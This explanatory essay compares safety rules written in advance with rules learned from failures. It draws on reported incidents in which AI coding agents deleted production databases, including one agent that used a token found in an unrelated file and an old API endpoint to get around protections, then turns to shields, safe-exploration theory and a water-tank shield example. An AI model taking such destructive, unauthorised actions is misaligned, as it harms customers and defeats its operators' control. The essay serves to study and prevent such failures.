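# Specifying safety limits in advance or learning them from failures

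## Two ways to decide what a system must never do

People who build autonomous systems usually set limits that hold whatever task the system is doing. An autopilot must not fly a plane into the ground, a driverless taxi must not hit a pedestrian, and an AI agent with access to a company's records must not destroy them. Designers can foresee a harm and write a rule before the system first acts, or they can wait until something goes wrong and write a rule based on the accident. Most products have some rules of each kind. The difference matters most when even one accident is unacceptable, because a rule based on an accident can only prevent later ones.

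An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can run commands and call other services as well as write text. Agents that help programmers often have access to a database and the power to delete it. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent was a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it had a routine task in the firm's staging environment, a test copy that customers never see. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to clear it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live production database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I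 was given'* that the agent had found the token it used for Railway's API (the interface through which programs send the service commands) in an unrelated file.

Railway learned from this. Until that week, its API deleted volumes immediately, with no undo, while a person who deleted one from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway then extended the 48 hours to the API. It gave its reason in *Changelog #0288* (2026): "We shipped this after seeing an AI agent deleting a production database".

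Supabase, another database host, offers AI agents a connection with a read-only mode. In that mode, the agent's queries run under a database user without permission to change anything, and the tools that would alter a project are switched off. This limit can be set before anyone has lost a database, but someone has to turn it on. Supabase recommends the mode, and its dashboard generates a connection address with the options filled in, but an address without those options lets the agent write to every project in the account.

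### States, actions and the shield

A *safety floor* is the set of actions or outcomes a system must never allow, whatever its goal. For PocketOS the floor might be an outcome ("customer data never disappears for good") or an action ("no agent ever deletes a production volume"). A floor defined by an outcome covers causes nobody thought to list, but it is much harder to check before the system acts. A *specification* is a precise statement, written in advance, of what counts as unsafe, so "be careful with production" is too vague to qualify. For example, at PlanetScale, a third database company, the connection for agents blocks any UPDATE or DELETE command that lacks a WHERE clause (the part that selects which rows to touch) and any TRUNCATE command, which empties a table.

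A *shield* is a component separate from the acting system that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project configuration, where the agent could read them, but they did not stop the deletion. They were not a separate check, only advice to the same model that proposed the action. Railway had protections on its dashboard and in its own assistant, but they did not cover every route, and the agent bypassed them by calling an old API endpoint directly. Read-only mode has the same weakness because it limits only one connection, and an agent that finds a key with broader permissions in a file can use another.

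Researchers describe what a shield does with three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as which environment the agent is working in, which token it holds, what the volume contains, and whether a backup exists. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a given state. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions, and it assigns each action a probability in each state.

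Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the shield as a function S(s, a) that equals 1 when action a is safe in state s and 0 when it is unsafe. To apply it, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the shield's value, then divide by the sum Z of what is left:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PocketOS agent, when stuck, would ask its user for help with probability 0.5, retry with 0.3 and delete the volume with 0.2. A shield scores the deletion 0 and the other two actions 1, multiplies each probability by its score, and divides the results by their sum, 0.8. The agent then asks with probability 0.625, retries with 0.375 and never deletes the volume. The ratio between asking and retrying is unchanged.

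If every action scores 0, there is nothing left to divide, and the system needs a *fallback action*: one known to be safe that it can take when everything else is blocked or uncertain. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose running example is a delivery drone, suggest braking or landing. For a database agent the obvious fallback is to stop and ask a person. (Stopping isn't safe everywhere. An agent that halts midway through restructuring a table may leave the table half changed.)

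A shield can also act either before or after the agent chooses an action. Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, from a post-shield, which overrides an unsafe choice. Supabase's read-only mode resembles both. The agent's list omits tools that change a project, but the agent can still write any query, and the database rejects those that would alter data.

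Some harms take more than one step, so checking each action separately is not enough. Deleting a backup does no immediate harm, but it means the next disk failure or mistaken command destroys the data for good. To catch such harms, a shield looks ahead using an *environment model*, a description of how the world can respond to each action. In the strictest version, Koenighofer and colleagues count an action as safe only if the agent can keep out of unsafe states afterwards whatever the environment does. Engineers can compute such a shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, the old API path also made the volume's backups look unavailable. A shield whose model had backups surviving every deletion would have rated the command as recoverable and allowed it.

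That would be a *missed hazard*, an unsafe action that the floor lets through. The opposite error is a *false block*, a safe action that the floor stops. PlanetScale's rule can lead to both. It stops a developer from emptying a scratch table with a plain DELETE, even though the table holds nothing of value. But a DELETE whose WHERE clause happens to match every row satisfies the rule as worded and empties the table.

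### Source, form and timing

A *learned refusal rule* is a rule that a person or program derived from one or more observed failures to block an action. Railway's 48-hour delay fits this definition, although the API still accepts deletion requests and blocks only immediate, permanent deletion.

"Learned" and "specified" describe where a rule comes from. What form the rule takes and when it can change are separate matters, so a learned rule need not be a neural network that keeps adjusting itself, and a specified rule need not be a fixed piece of logic that someone can prove correct.

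Railway's rule came from a failure, and it is ordinary code. The same is true of a change made after an earlier accident at Replit, a company that sells an AI coding tool. Its agent deleted data from a customer's production database in July 2025, and Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically (Fortune, 2025). Conversely, a rule that designers knew in advance can rely on a trained classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that passes each command through a classifier. Anthropic's designers chose its targets beforehand, without needing an accident to identify them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier should block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Training is used only to judge whether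 a particular command is one of these.

A lesson can also be written as a plain sentence. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for an incident after each step an agent takes, cleans up after any it finds, and has the agent write a rule to prevent a repeat. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The resulting rule blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders", and a language model judges whether a new plan matches.

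| Rule | Where it came from | Form | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode (Supabase) | Foresight | Database permission | When the user connects with another setting |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Foresight | Trained classifier | When the company updates it |
| 48-hour delay on API deletions (Railway) | Failure | Code | When the company ships a new version |
| Rules written after incidents (Xiao and colleagues) | Failure | A sentence that a language model applies | Automatically, after each incident |
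| Table of catastrophic actions (Shperberg and colleagues) | Failure | List of state-action pairs | Automatically, after each catastrophe |

A rule's source determines whether it covers the *first failure*, meaning the first time a given kind of harm happens, before anyone could have learned a rule against it from experience. Its form determines which errors to expect and whether anyone can check the rule exhaustively. A list of exact state-action pairs never blocks a safe action, provided every entry is right, but it doesn't cover similar volumes that aren't listed. A classifier can recognise new cases but will sometimes get them wrong. The timing determines who can tighten or loosen the limit once the system is running. Even a rule that designers wrote in advance can change. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that raise or lower the level of risk they allow as the agent's behaviour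 changes.

Some entries in the source column are not clear-cut. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, so the company had foreseen that somebody might delete a volume by mistake, but it had not extended the delay to deletions made by programs. PocketOS was also not the first customer to find this gap. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that immediate, permanent deletion through the API was the documented behaviour. Railway already had the information, but an accident leads to a rule only when someone with the power to change the product treats it as a fault.

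Shperberg and colleagues study learning from catastrophes, but they write that if designers can identify a catastrophic action in advance, it should simply be removed from the agent's options. They reserve learning for catastrophes nobody foresaw. By that standard, an agent should never have had to learn from experience not to delete a production database.

### When one failure is too many

Shperberg and colleagues open with a toddler who touches a hot stove and never does it again. Learning from failure is acceptable in this case because the burn is small, it heals, and only the toddler is hurt. In their next example, a self-driving car rear-ends the car in front, so the harm falls partly on a stranger. A first failure is unacceptable if the harm is irreversible, is very large, or falls on people who did not accept the risk.

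PocketOS's data loss was reversible largely because Railway keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive talking to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. A television show was less lucky when an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

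The size of the first accident matters because learning from failures means accepting one accident to prevent later ones. That can be worthwhile for a scratched bumper, but no number of prevented repeats makes up for an accident that closes the company or kills the passengers. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account, so the damage could have gone well beyond one volume.

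The PocketOS deletion clearly fails the test of who bears the harm, because it hurt rental companies that had no part in Crane's choice of agent and host. Some of them could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists the rental companies among the parties harmed.

Whether a failure is the first also depends on whose failures are counted. Shperberg and colleagues let a group of agents share one table, so that a mistake by any of them blocks the action for all. Companies share no such table. Replit's accident in 2025 did not protect Railway's customers in 2026. Three months after the PocketOS incident, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database it mistook for a test one, and that backups saved only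 part of the data. The hazard was well known by then, but it was still a first failure for the people who lost their data.

### Product posture

Customers experience these choices as a *product posture*, which consists of what the product does by default in uncertain cases, what its maker promises, who bears the first failure, and how the product's limits change after release.

A product *fails closed* if it blocks an action when unsure and *fails open* if it allows the action. PostgreSQL, the database software underneath Supabase, fails closed on access. PostgreSQL's *5.7. Privileges* describes a default in which, for most kinds of objects, only the owner or an administrator with unlimited rights can do anything with a new object until someone grants permission. Railway's API failed open, running any request with a valid token regardless of who or what had sent it. This wasn't exactly careless,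 because automated deployment scripts rely on commands that run without human confirmation, and a confirmation step would have produced false blocks all day. Crane wanted one anyway, in a form that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's 48-hour delay partly avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed, since a deletion that anyone can undo is much less dangerous to allow.

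Failing closed can also leave a system with no limits in practice, because users who are blocked too often may turn the checks off. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people got tired of clicking and stopped reading what they approved, and some developers turned to a setting that skips all the checks.

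A learned rule and a permission differ most visibly in what a company can promise. After the deletion, Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which covers one kind of accident, known because it had already harmed a customer. Supabase can promise, before the first query, that a read-only connection will not write to any database. This promise is broader, but the product is less useful because an agent that cannot write cannot do the part of a developer's work that involves making changes. If a failure does occur, it will be of a kind the permission doesn't cover, such as an agent reading private records and sending them somewhere it shouldn't.

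Developers then tighten or loosen limits after release. Railway tightened its API within days of an accident. Anthropic loosened Claude Code's limits in August 2026, when it replaced the default of asking users to approve everything with the classifier for individual and team plans. It made the new mode optional for enterprise customers at first to give their administrators time to review the change.

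## What can be learned before the first failure

The PocketOS deletion was foreseeable. A danger that nobody has foreseen is harder to handle, because no specification covers it and nobody has yet learned a rule against it from an accident. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a program can infer from data, has fairly exact results on how much a system can learn about such a danger without causing the harm. If the system can only try things and see what happens, it can learn nothing about the danger before causing the harm.

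### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives a harsher version, in which one action has unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the two actions, so even the best algorithm can only guess.

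Trial and error solves the problem easily if the agent can leave Hell. The agent tries both actions, remembers which was bad and never takes that one again. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work this way, and their guarantees depend on the agent being able to leave bad states.

These guarantees usually concern *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent collected and the reward a good reference policy would have collected. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks to zero over time. The agent can then try everything once, because any early loss becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough future.

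That reasoning fails if losses can be unlimited or if the agent can get stuck, so researchers assume that neither can happen. In bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs, they assume that rewards have a limit. When actions change the agent's situation, they assume that someone resets the agent after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Some researchers instead compare the agent with the best policy starting from its current state. By that measure, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly.

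The reset assumption holds for a staging environment, which a developer can rebuild after every run, but not for a production database. The PocketOS agent was doing staging work when it deleted a production database.

### Why a low average risk is not enough

An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). To have a 99% chance, it needs a risk of about one in a million per step.

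It doesn't help much either if the average risk shrinks as the run gets longer. If the risk per step is one divided by the square root of the total number of steps, the agent runs a 1% risk at each step of a 10,000-step run and a 0.1% risk at each step of a million-step run. The average risk approaches zero, as an ordinary regret guarantee requires. But the expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could carry on after each one, rises from 100 to 1,000, and its chance of avoiding them all is almost zero.

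Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change what the agent tries to maximise. At each step t the agent sees an input xₜ and chooses an action yₜ. Its payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is a number between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Ordinary algorithms maximise the sum of payoffs. Here the objective is their product:

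μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps, so a single payoff of zero makes that chance zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

### Asking a mentor

In this model the agent learns from a *mentor*, whom it can ask at any step to show what they would do. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want regret to shrink to zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

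A mentor's answer about one situation is useless elsewhere unless situations resemble each other in a way that matters. The paper calls its assumption *local generalization*. Let πᵐ(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ the distance between two situations. Then for some constant L,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation reduces safety only slightly, and the possible reduction grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

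The paper's first result, Theorem 4.1, is negative. Even with both a mentor and local generalization, worst-case regret goes to 1 for any algorithm that asks the mentor questions at a rate that goes to zero. In the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause one.

The proof uses a world in which small mistakes add up. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

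In an invented example with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 100 questions and L = 1, a wrong choice carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. The agent guesses wrong on about half a million steps, so its chance of surviving is roughly four in a million. The number of sections has to be chosen with care, because with as many sections as steps, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would have a fair chance of surviving.

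The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Theorem 5.2 gives the positive result for simpler policies. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that can be learned in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if an adversary cannot choose the inputs exactly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can reproduce. Under that assumption, total regret and the share of inputs on which the learner asks the mentor for help both go to zero.

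The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that disagreed. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor before acting. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

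Convergence can be slow. If one number describes each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power 5/6 and the bound on regret shrinks as T to the power −1/3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps are 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01. With ten numbers per situation, they are about 720,000 questions and a regret of about 0.5, so they guarantee very little. Describing the situation of an agent working on a company's servers takes far more than ten numbers.

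The approach also depends on how distance is measured. A command that deletes a test volume and one that deletes a production volume can differ by a single identifier. If the measured distance between them is small, the agent will apply the mentor's approval of one to the other without asking. To place them far apart, whoever builds the measure must already know that the difference between test and production matters.

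The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is, since the agent only approaches the mentor's record. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no almost-always-safe mentor, it may be better to avoid it. Their 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. In that setting, regret still grows more slowly than time but no longer goes to zero.

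### Refusing when nobody is there to ask

A mentor may be unavailable, too expensive or responsible for thousands of agents at once. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always *abstain*, which earns 0. It can instead *commit*, or carry out a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The distance of an input x from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the input is. Committing is worthwhile at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

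Their Theorem 4.1 concerns algorithms that always commit on the first step, as standard bandit algorithms do when they try every action once. If the average unfamiliarity of inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which such an algorithm has infinite expected regret. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let committing earn r(x, 1) = 1 − L‖x‖, which is positive near the origin and falls steadily with distance.
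2. Abstaining on the first step would have earned 0, so the regret from committing is at least 0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖) = L‖x₁‖ − 1.
3. The expected value of this is L times the average of ‖x₁‖, minus 1, and that is infinite.
4. Regret on a later step is never negative, so nothing that follows can reduce the total.

An infinite average is a strong assumption. It holds only if extremely strange inputs, though rare, are not rare enough to offset how strange they are. With less extreme inputs, the expected loss from a blind first step is finite, though it may still be large.

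Theorem 4.2 covers the case where every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose each input lies at distance T, the length of the run, and the agent is equally likely to be in a good world or a bad one. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and loses LT − 1 each time in the bad one. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining. If it ever commits and the world is bad, it loses an amount proportional to T in a single step. If it never commits and the world is good, it misses out on earning T. Its expected regret grows in proportion to T either way, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks.

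A product that meets only unfamiliar cases must either refuse everything or risk damaging the customer's property. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent has to refuse. Waiting does not help, because refusals produce no information. The maker has to supply experience with these cases by testing on copies, letting the agent fail in a simulator, or having a person handle the early cases. The maker can also sell a narrower product that meets fewer unfamiliar inputs.

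The agent can do better when some inputs are familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the origin and always abstains on the unfamiliar inputs outside it. Inside the region, it learns when to refuse from its own mistakes. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show, after allowing for noise and for variation within the cube, that committing there does harm. It then abstains in that cube permanently.

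The radius of the region limits the size of those mistakes. Liaw and Plaut set it to the natural logarithm of T, which for a million steps is about 14. With L = 1, the worst possible loss from one commitment is then about 14, and a few dozen good steps can make up for it. In effect the algorithm learns only where mistakes are recoverable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which a long enough run can make up for any given error. That does not hold for a death. The algorithm also needs L and the noise level in advance.

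### What can stand in for a failure

To learn about a danger without experiencing it, a system needs another source of information. The theoretical work uses four such sources, often in combination.

| Substitute | What someone must supply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full prior knowledge | An exact statement of which states or actions are unsafe | The statement omits a hazard |
| A known safe policy with slack | A way of acting that stays within the limit by a known margin | Conditions change and the margin disappears |
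| A mentor | Someone reliable who answers before the agent acts | The mentor is wrong, slow or absent |
| Similarity between situations | A measure of distance and a limit on how fast danger can rise with it | Danger jumps suddenly between two similar cases |

If a known policy stays below a limit on average cost, an agent can use the slack to experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is an average of 10 per episode, the known policy costs 6, and no experiment can cost more than 46. An agent that experiments in one episode out of ten has an average cost of at most 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 46 = 10, though each experimental episode may cost as much as 46. The method suits harms that vary in amount, such as wear or wasted fuel. It doesn't suit a limit that a single event can permanently violate, and it needs a known worst case, which an unforeseen catastrophe lacks.

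Papers from 2026 on keeping an agent safe while it learns all start from some of these substitutes. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, imagine a Mars rover that doesn't know which ground is safe. They give it a set of starting positions known to be safe, a map of where each move leads, and a limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. Without the starting positions, they note, the rover's first action "would be unconstrained".

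The rover measures the ground where it stands, allows for error, and infers which nearby positions are safe. For example, if the safety score must stay above 0, is at least 0.6 where the rover stands, and can fall by at most 0.2 per metre, then every position less than three metres away is safe. The rover enters a new position only if it can also get back. On real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe positions as an older method, without violating the safety limit. The safety guarantee holds with a probability that the user sets. This probability covers the entire run, so it does not fall with each step like the 0.9999 in the earlier example.

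Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that something like L is necessary. An agent that stays in its safe zone collects data only there, so to enlarge the zone it must infer something about places it has not visited, and that requires some form of continuity. Their method also needs a rough environment model whose predictions always include the true outcome. The method enlarges the zone until the data support no further expansion, and the final zone may be smaller than the truly safe one.

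Two other papers rely on a safe policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, get one from existing data or a simulator. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, and the safe policy takes over if the total would reach the budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that without prior knowledge safety is "generally ill-posed". They assume a model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe, with room to spare, under every model within that bound. Both papers limit the expected cost of an episode, so individual episodes may still exceed the limit. Murali and colleagues and Yang and colleagues require every state the agent visits to be safe, which is closer to a safety floor.

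The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its first episodes to estimate a safe policy if it isn't given one, and it may break the limits while doing so. The paper bounds the violation in each of these episodes, and every policy the algorithm runs afterward is safe. The total violation is therefore at most the per-episode bound times the number of estimating episodes. The guarantee of safe policies starts too late for harms that are unacceptable even once.

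### Fewer failures instead of none

Some researchers accept failures and try to make them rare. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent whose only safety information is a signal that a catastrophic failure has just happened. They state that such an agent cannot avoid failure entirely, because it must fail a few times to learn what failure is.

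Their agent learns a *safety critic*, a function that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. They train it to overestimate this likelihood, so that its errors tend towards caution. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and draws again, up to 100 times, if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. If no draw passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate, so this shield learned from failures can still let through an action it rates as dangerous.

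Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the probability of failure stays below a bound after each policy update. They also prove that if the allowed failure rate tightens at the right speed, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of experience, so a hundred times as much experience raises the bound on failures at most tenfold. This improves on a constant failure rate, but the bound still grows. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's result with a mentor, the agent's extra chance of even one catastrophe goes to zero.

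In five simulated robot tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the allowed rate to zero. Early in training the critic has too little data to be accurate, so the agent is least protected when it first fails.

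A learner can also fail fewer times by not trying to learn everything. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) show that, for a given controller, a constraint only has to exclude the unsafe actions that the controller would otherwise prefer to the best safe action. They call these actions the critical set. In their example, a simple simulated hovercraft learned a nearly ideal safe controller from 196 samples, although it had mapped only part of the safe actions. It still entered the failure state four times.

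### How much a clean record shows

When a company points out that its product has run for months without a catastrophe, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, this rate is about 3/n.

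In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a procedure, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can rule out a rate above about 1%, but not a rate of one in 200.

Showing that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at a thousand a day. An agent needs roughly that rate for a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, so its developers would have to test it for 300 times as many steps as they mean to use it. The ratio is the same for any length of use. One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, even if the developers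 change nothing afterwards. If they do change something, the old trials count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The trials must also resemble real use, because three million routine queries are little evidence of what an agent does after a credential mismatch.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect appears only after a drug is on sale, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three over counts of spontaneous reports for stating its frequency. The listed frequency can therefore be higher than the true one, since 3/n is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

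*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can lead to poor decisions. Suppose an old braking system fails in 1% of emergencies and a new one has passed 100 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new one's failure rate is 3%, so a manager who compares those two figures would keep the old brakes, even if engineers have good reasons to expect the new ones to fail far less often. The paper recommends basing the estimate on all the available information, including what people knew before the first trial.

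When designers can name an action in advance, the most useful thing to know before any failure may be that the system has no means of taking it. If an agent's only login lacks permission to delete a database, engineers don't need three million clean trials to show that the agent won't delete it.

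## A shield computed from a written rule

Taking away a permission works for an action that is always unsafe, but many actions are safe only in some situations. Opening a water valve is fine when the tank is half empty but a mistake when it is nearly full. For such cases, engineers can give a program a specification and a model of the environment. Before the system first acts, the program works out which actions are safe in each situation. Computer scientists developed this method, called *shield synthesis*, for control software in general, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to programs that learn by trial and reward.

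### The rule and the model

The running example is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller has to learn to keep the heating bill low, and nobody knows beforehand how the cost depends on the water level. While the controller learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry. After opening or closing the inflow valve, the controller must also leave it in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

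Alshiekh and colleagues write these limits in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The top line requires the level to stay between empty and full. The other two require a valve that has just changed position to stay in its new position for two more steps.

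The method suits *safety properties*, meaning rules whose violation always shows after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows." The rule "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however late the drone is, it might still arrive. A shield can help with such a rule indirectly. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest stopping the drone from draining its battery on the way, since it could never arrive without power.

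The program also needs an environment model, which can be very coarse. In the tank's model, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 when the valve is open and 0 otherwise. It contains nothing about heating. The model must include everything the real tank can do, or the shield will miss hazards. If it also includes things the real tank never does, the shield will stop some safe actions.

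### A game against the environment

The program combines the rule and the model into one set of states. For the tank, each of the 602 states records the level, the valve's position and how long the valve has been in that position. The program then treats these states as positions in a two-player game. The system chooses an action, and the environment chooses any result that the model permits. The system loses if the game reaches a failure. The game has no probabilities, so a rare surge counts as much as a common one.

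The program solves the game backwards:

1. Mark every failure state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the system does, the environment can respond with a move to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. In each of them the shield allows an action only if all its possible results are unmarked. Writing D for the marked states and next(s, a, e) for the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s and the environment responds with e:

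allowed(s) = {a : next(s, a, e) is outside D for every e}

This takes time proportional to the number of states and moves. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because step 2 would otherwise have marked it, so the shield never leaves the system without a move.

The shield acts early because it is computed by working backwards. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything looks wrong. In their tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything seen so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later action would be sure to prevent.

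### A tank small enough to solve by hand

An invented tank illustrates the calculation. Its level runs from 0 to 8, and reaching either limit is a failure. An open valve raises the level by 1 or 2 each step, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. After opening or closing, the valve must stay in its new position for two steps.

At each level the valve is open or closed, and it is either free to change or has one more step to hold. That makes 28 states with a level between 1 and 7. The first round of the search marks three of them:

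- The valve has just opened, has one more open step to go, and the level is 6 or 7. The next step can add 2, which overflows the tank.
- The valve has just closed, has one more closed step to go, and the level is 1. The next step can empty the tank.

The second round adds nothing. A valve that is free to change always has at least one safe option, and a valve with one step left to hold is free after that step. The search ends with 25 safe states and this list of allowed actions:

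| Level | Closed valve, free to change | Open valve, free to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2 | Either | Must stay open |
| 3 | Either | Either |
| 4 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 5 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 6 | Must stay closed | Must close |
| 7 | Must stay closed | Must close |

If the valve opens when the level is 4, the next step takes the level to 5 or 6, and neither is a failure. But if the level reaches 6, the valve must stay open for one more step, which can take the level to 8 and overflow the tank. The shield therefore blocks the opening two steps before any overflow, whereas a check of only the next step would allow it. This is often a false block, since the tank overflows only if both steps add 2.

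The ban on closing below 3 rarely matters. A valve that has been open for two steps has raised the level by at least 2, so the level is already 3 or more. The ban applies only if the tank starts with the valve open and very little water.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the pressure in the pipe rises and the true inflow reaches 3. The shield still allows the valve to open at level 3, because according to its model the level can reach at most 7 before the valve may close. The real level rises from 3 to 6 to 9 and the tank overflows, although the controller took no action that the shield forbids.

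With the correct figure, the same calculation gives a stricter shield. If the inflow can be anything from 1 to 3, a closed valve may open only at level 1, where the worst case takes the level from 1 to 4 to 7. If the inflow can reach 4, the search marks every state and no shield exists, because opening the valve even at level 1 could overflow the tank, and never opening it could drain the tank. The engineers would have to buy a bigger tank or give up the holding rule.

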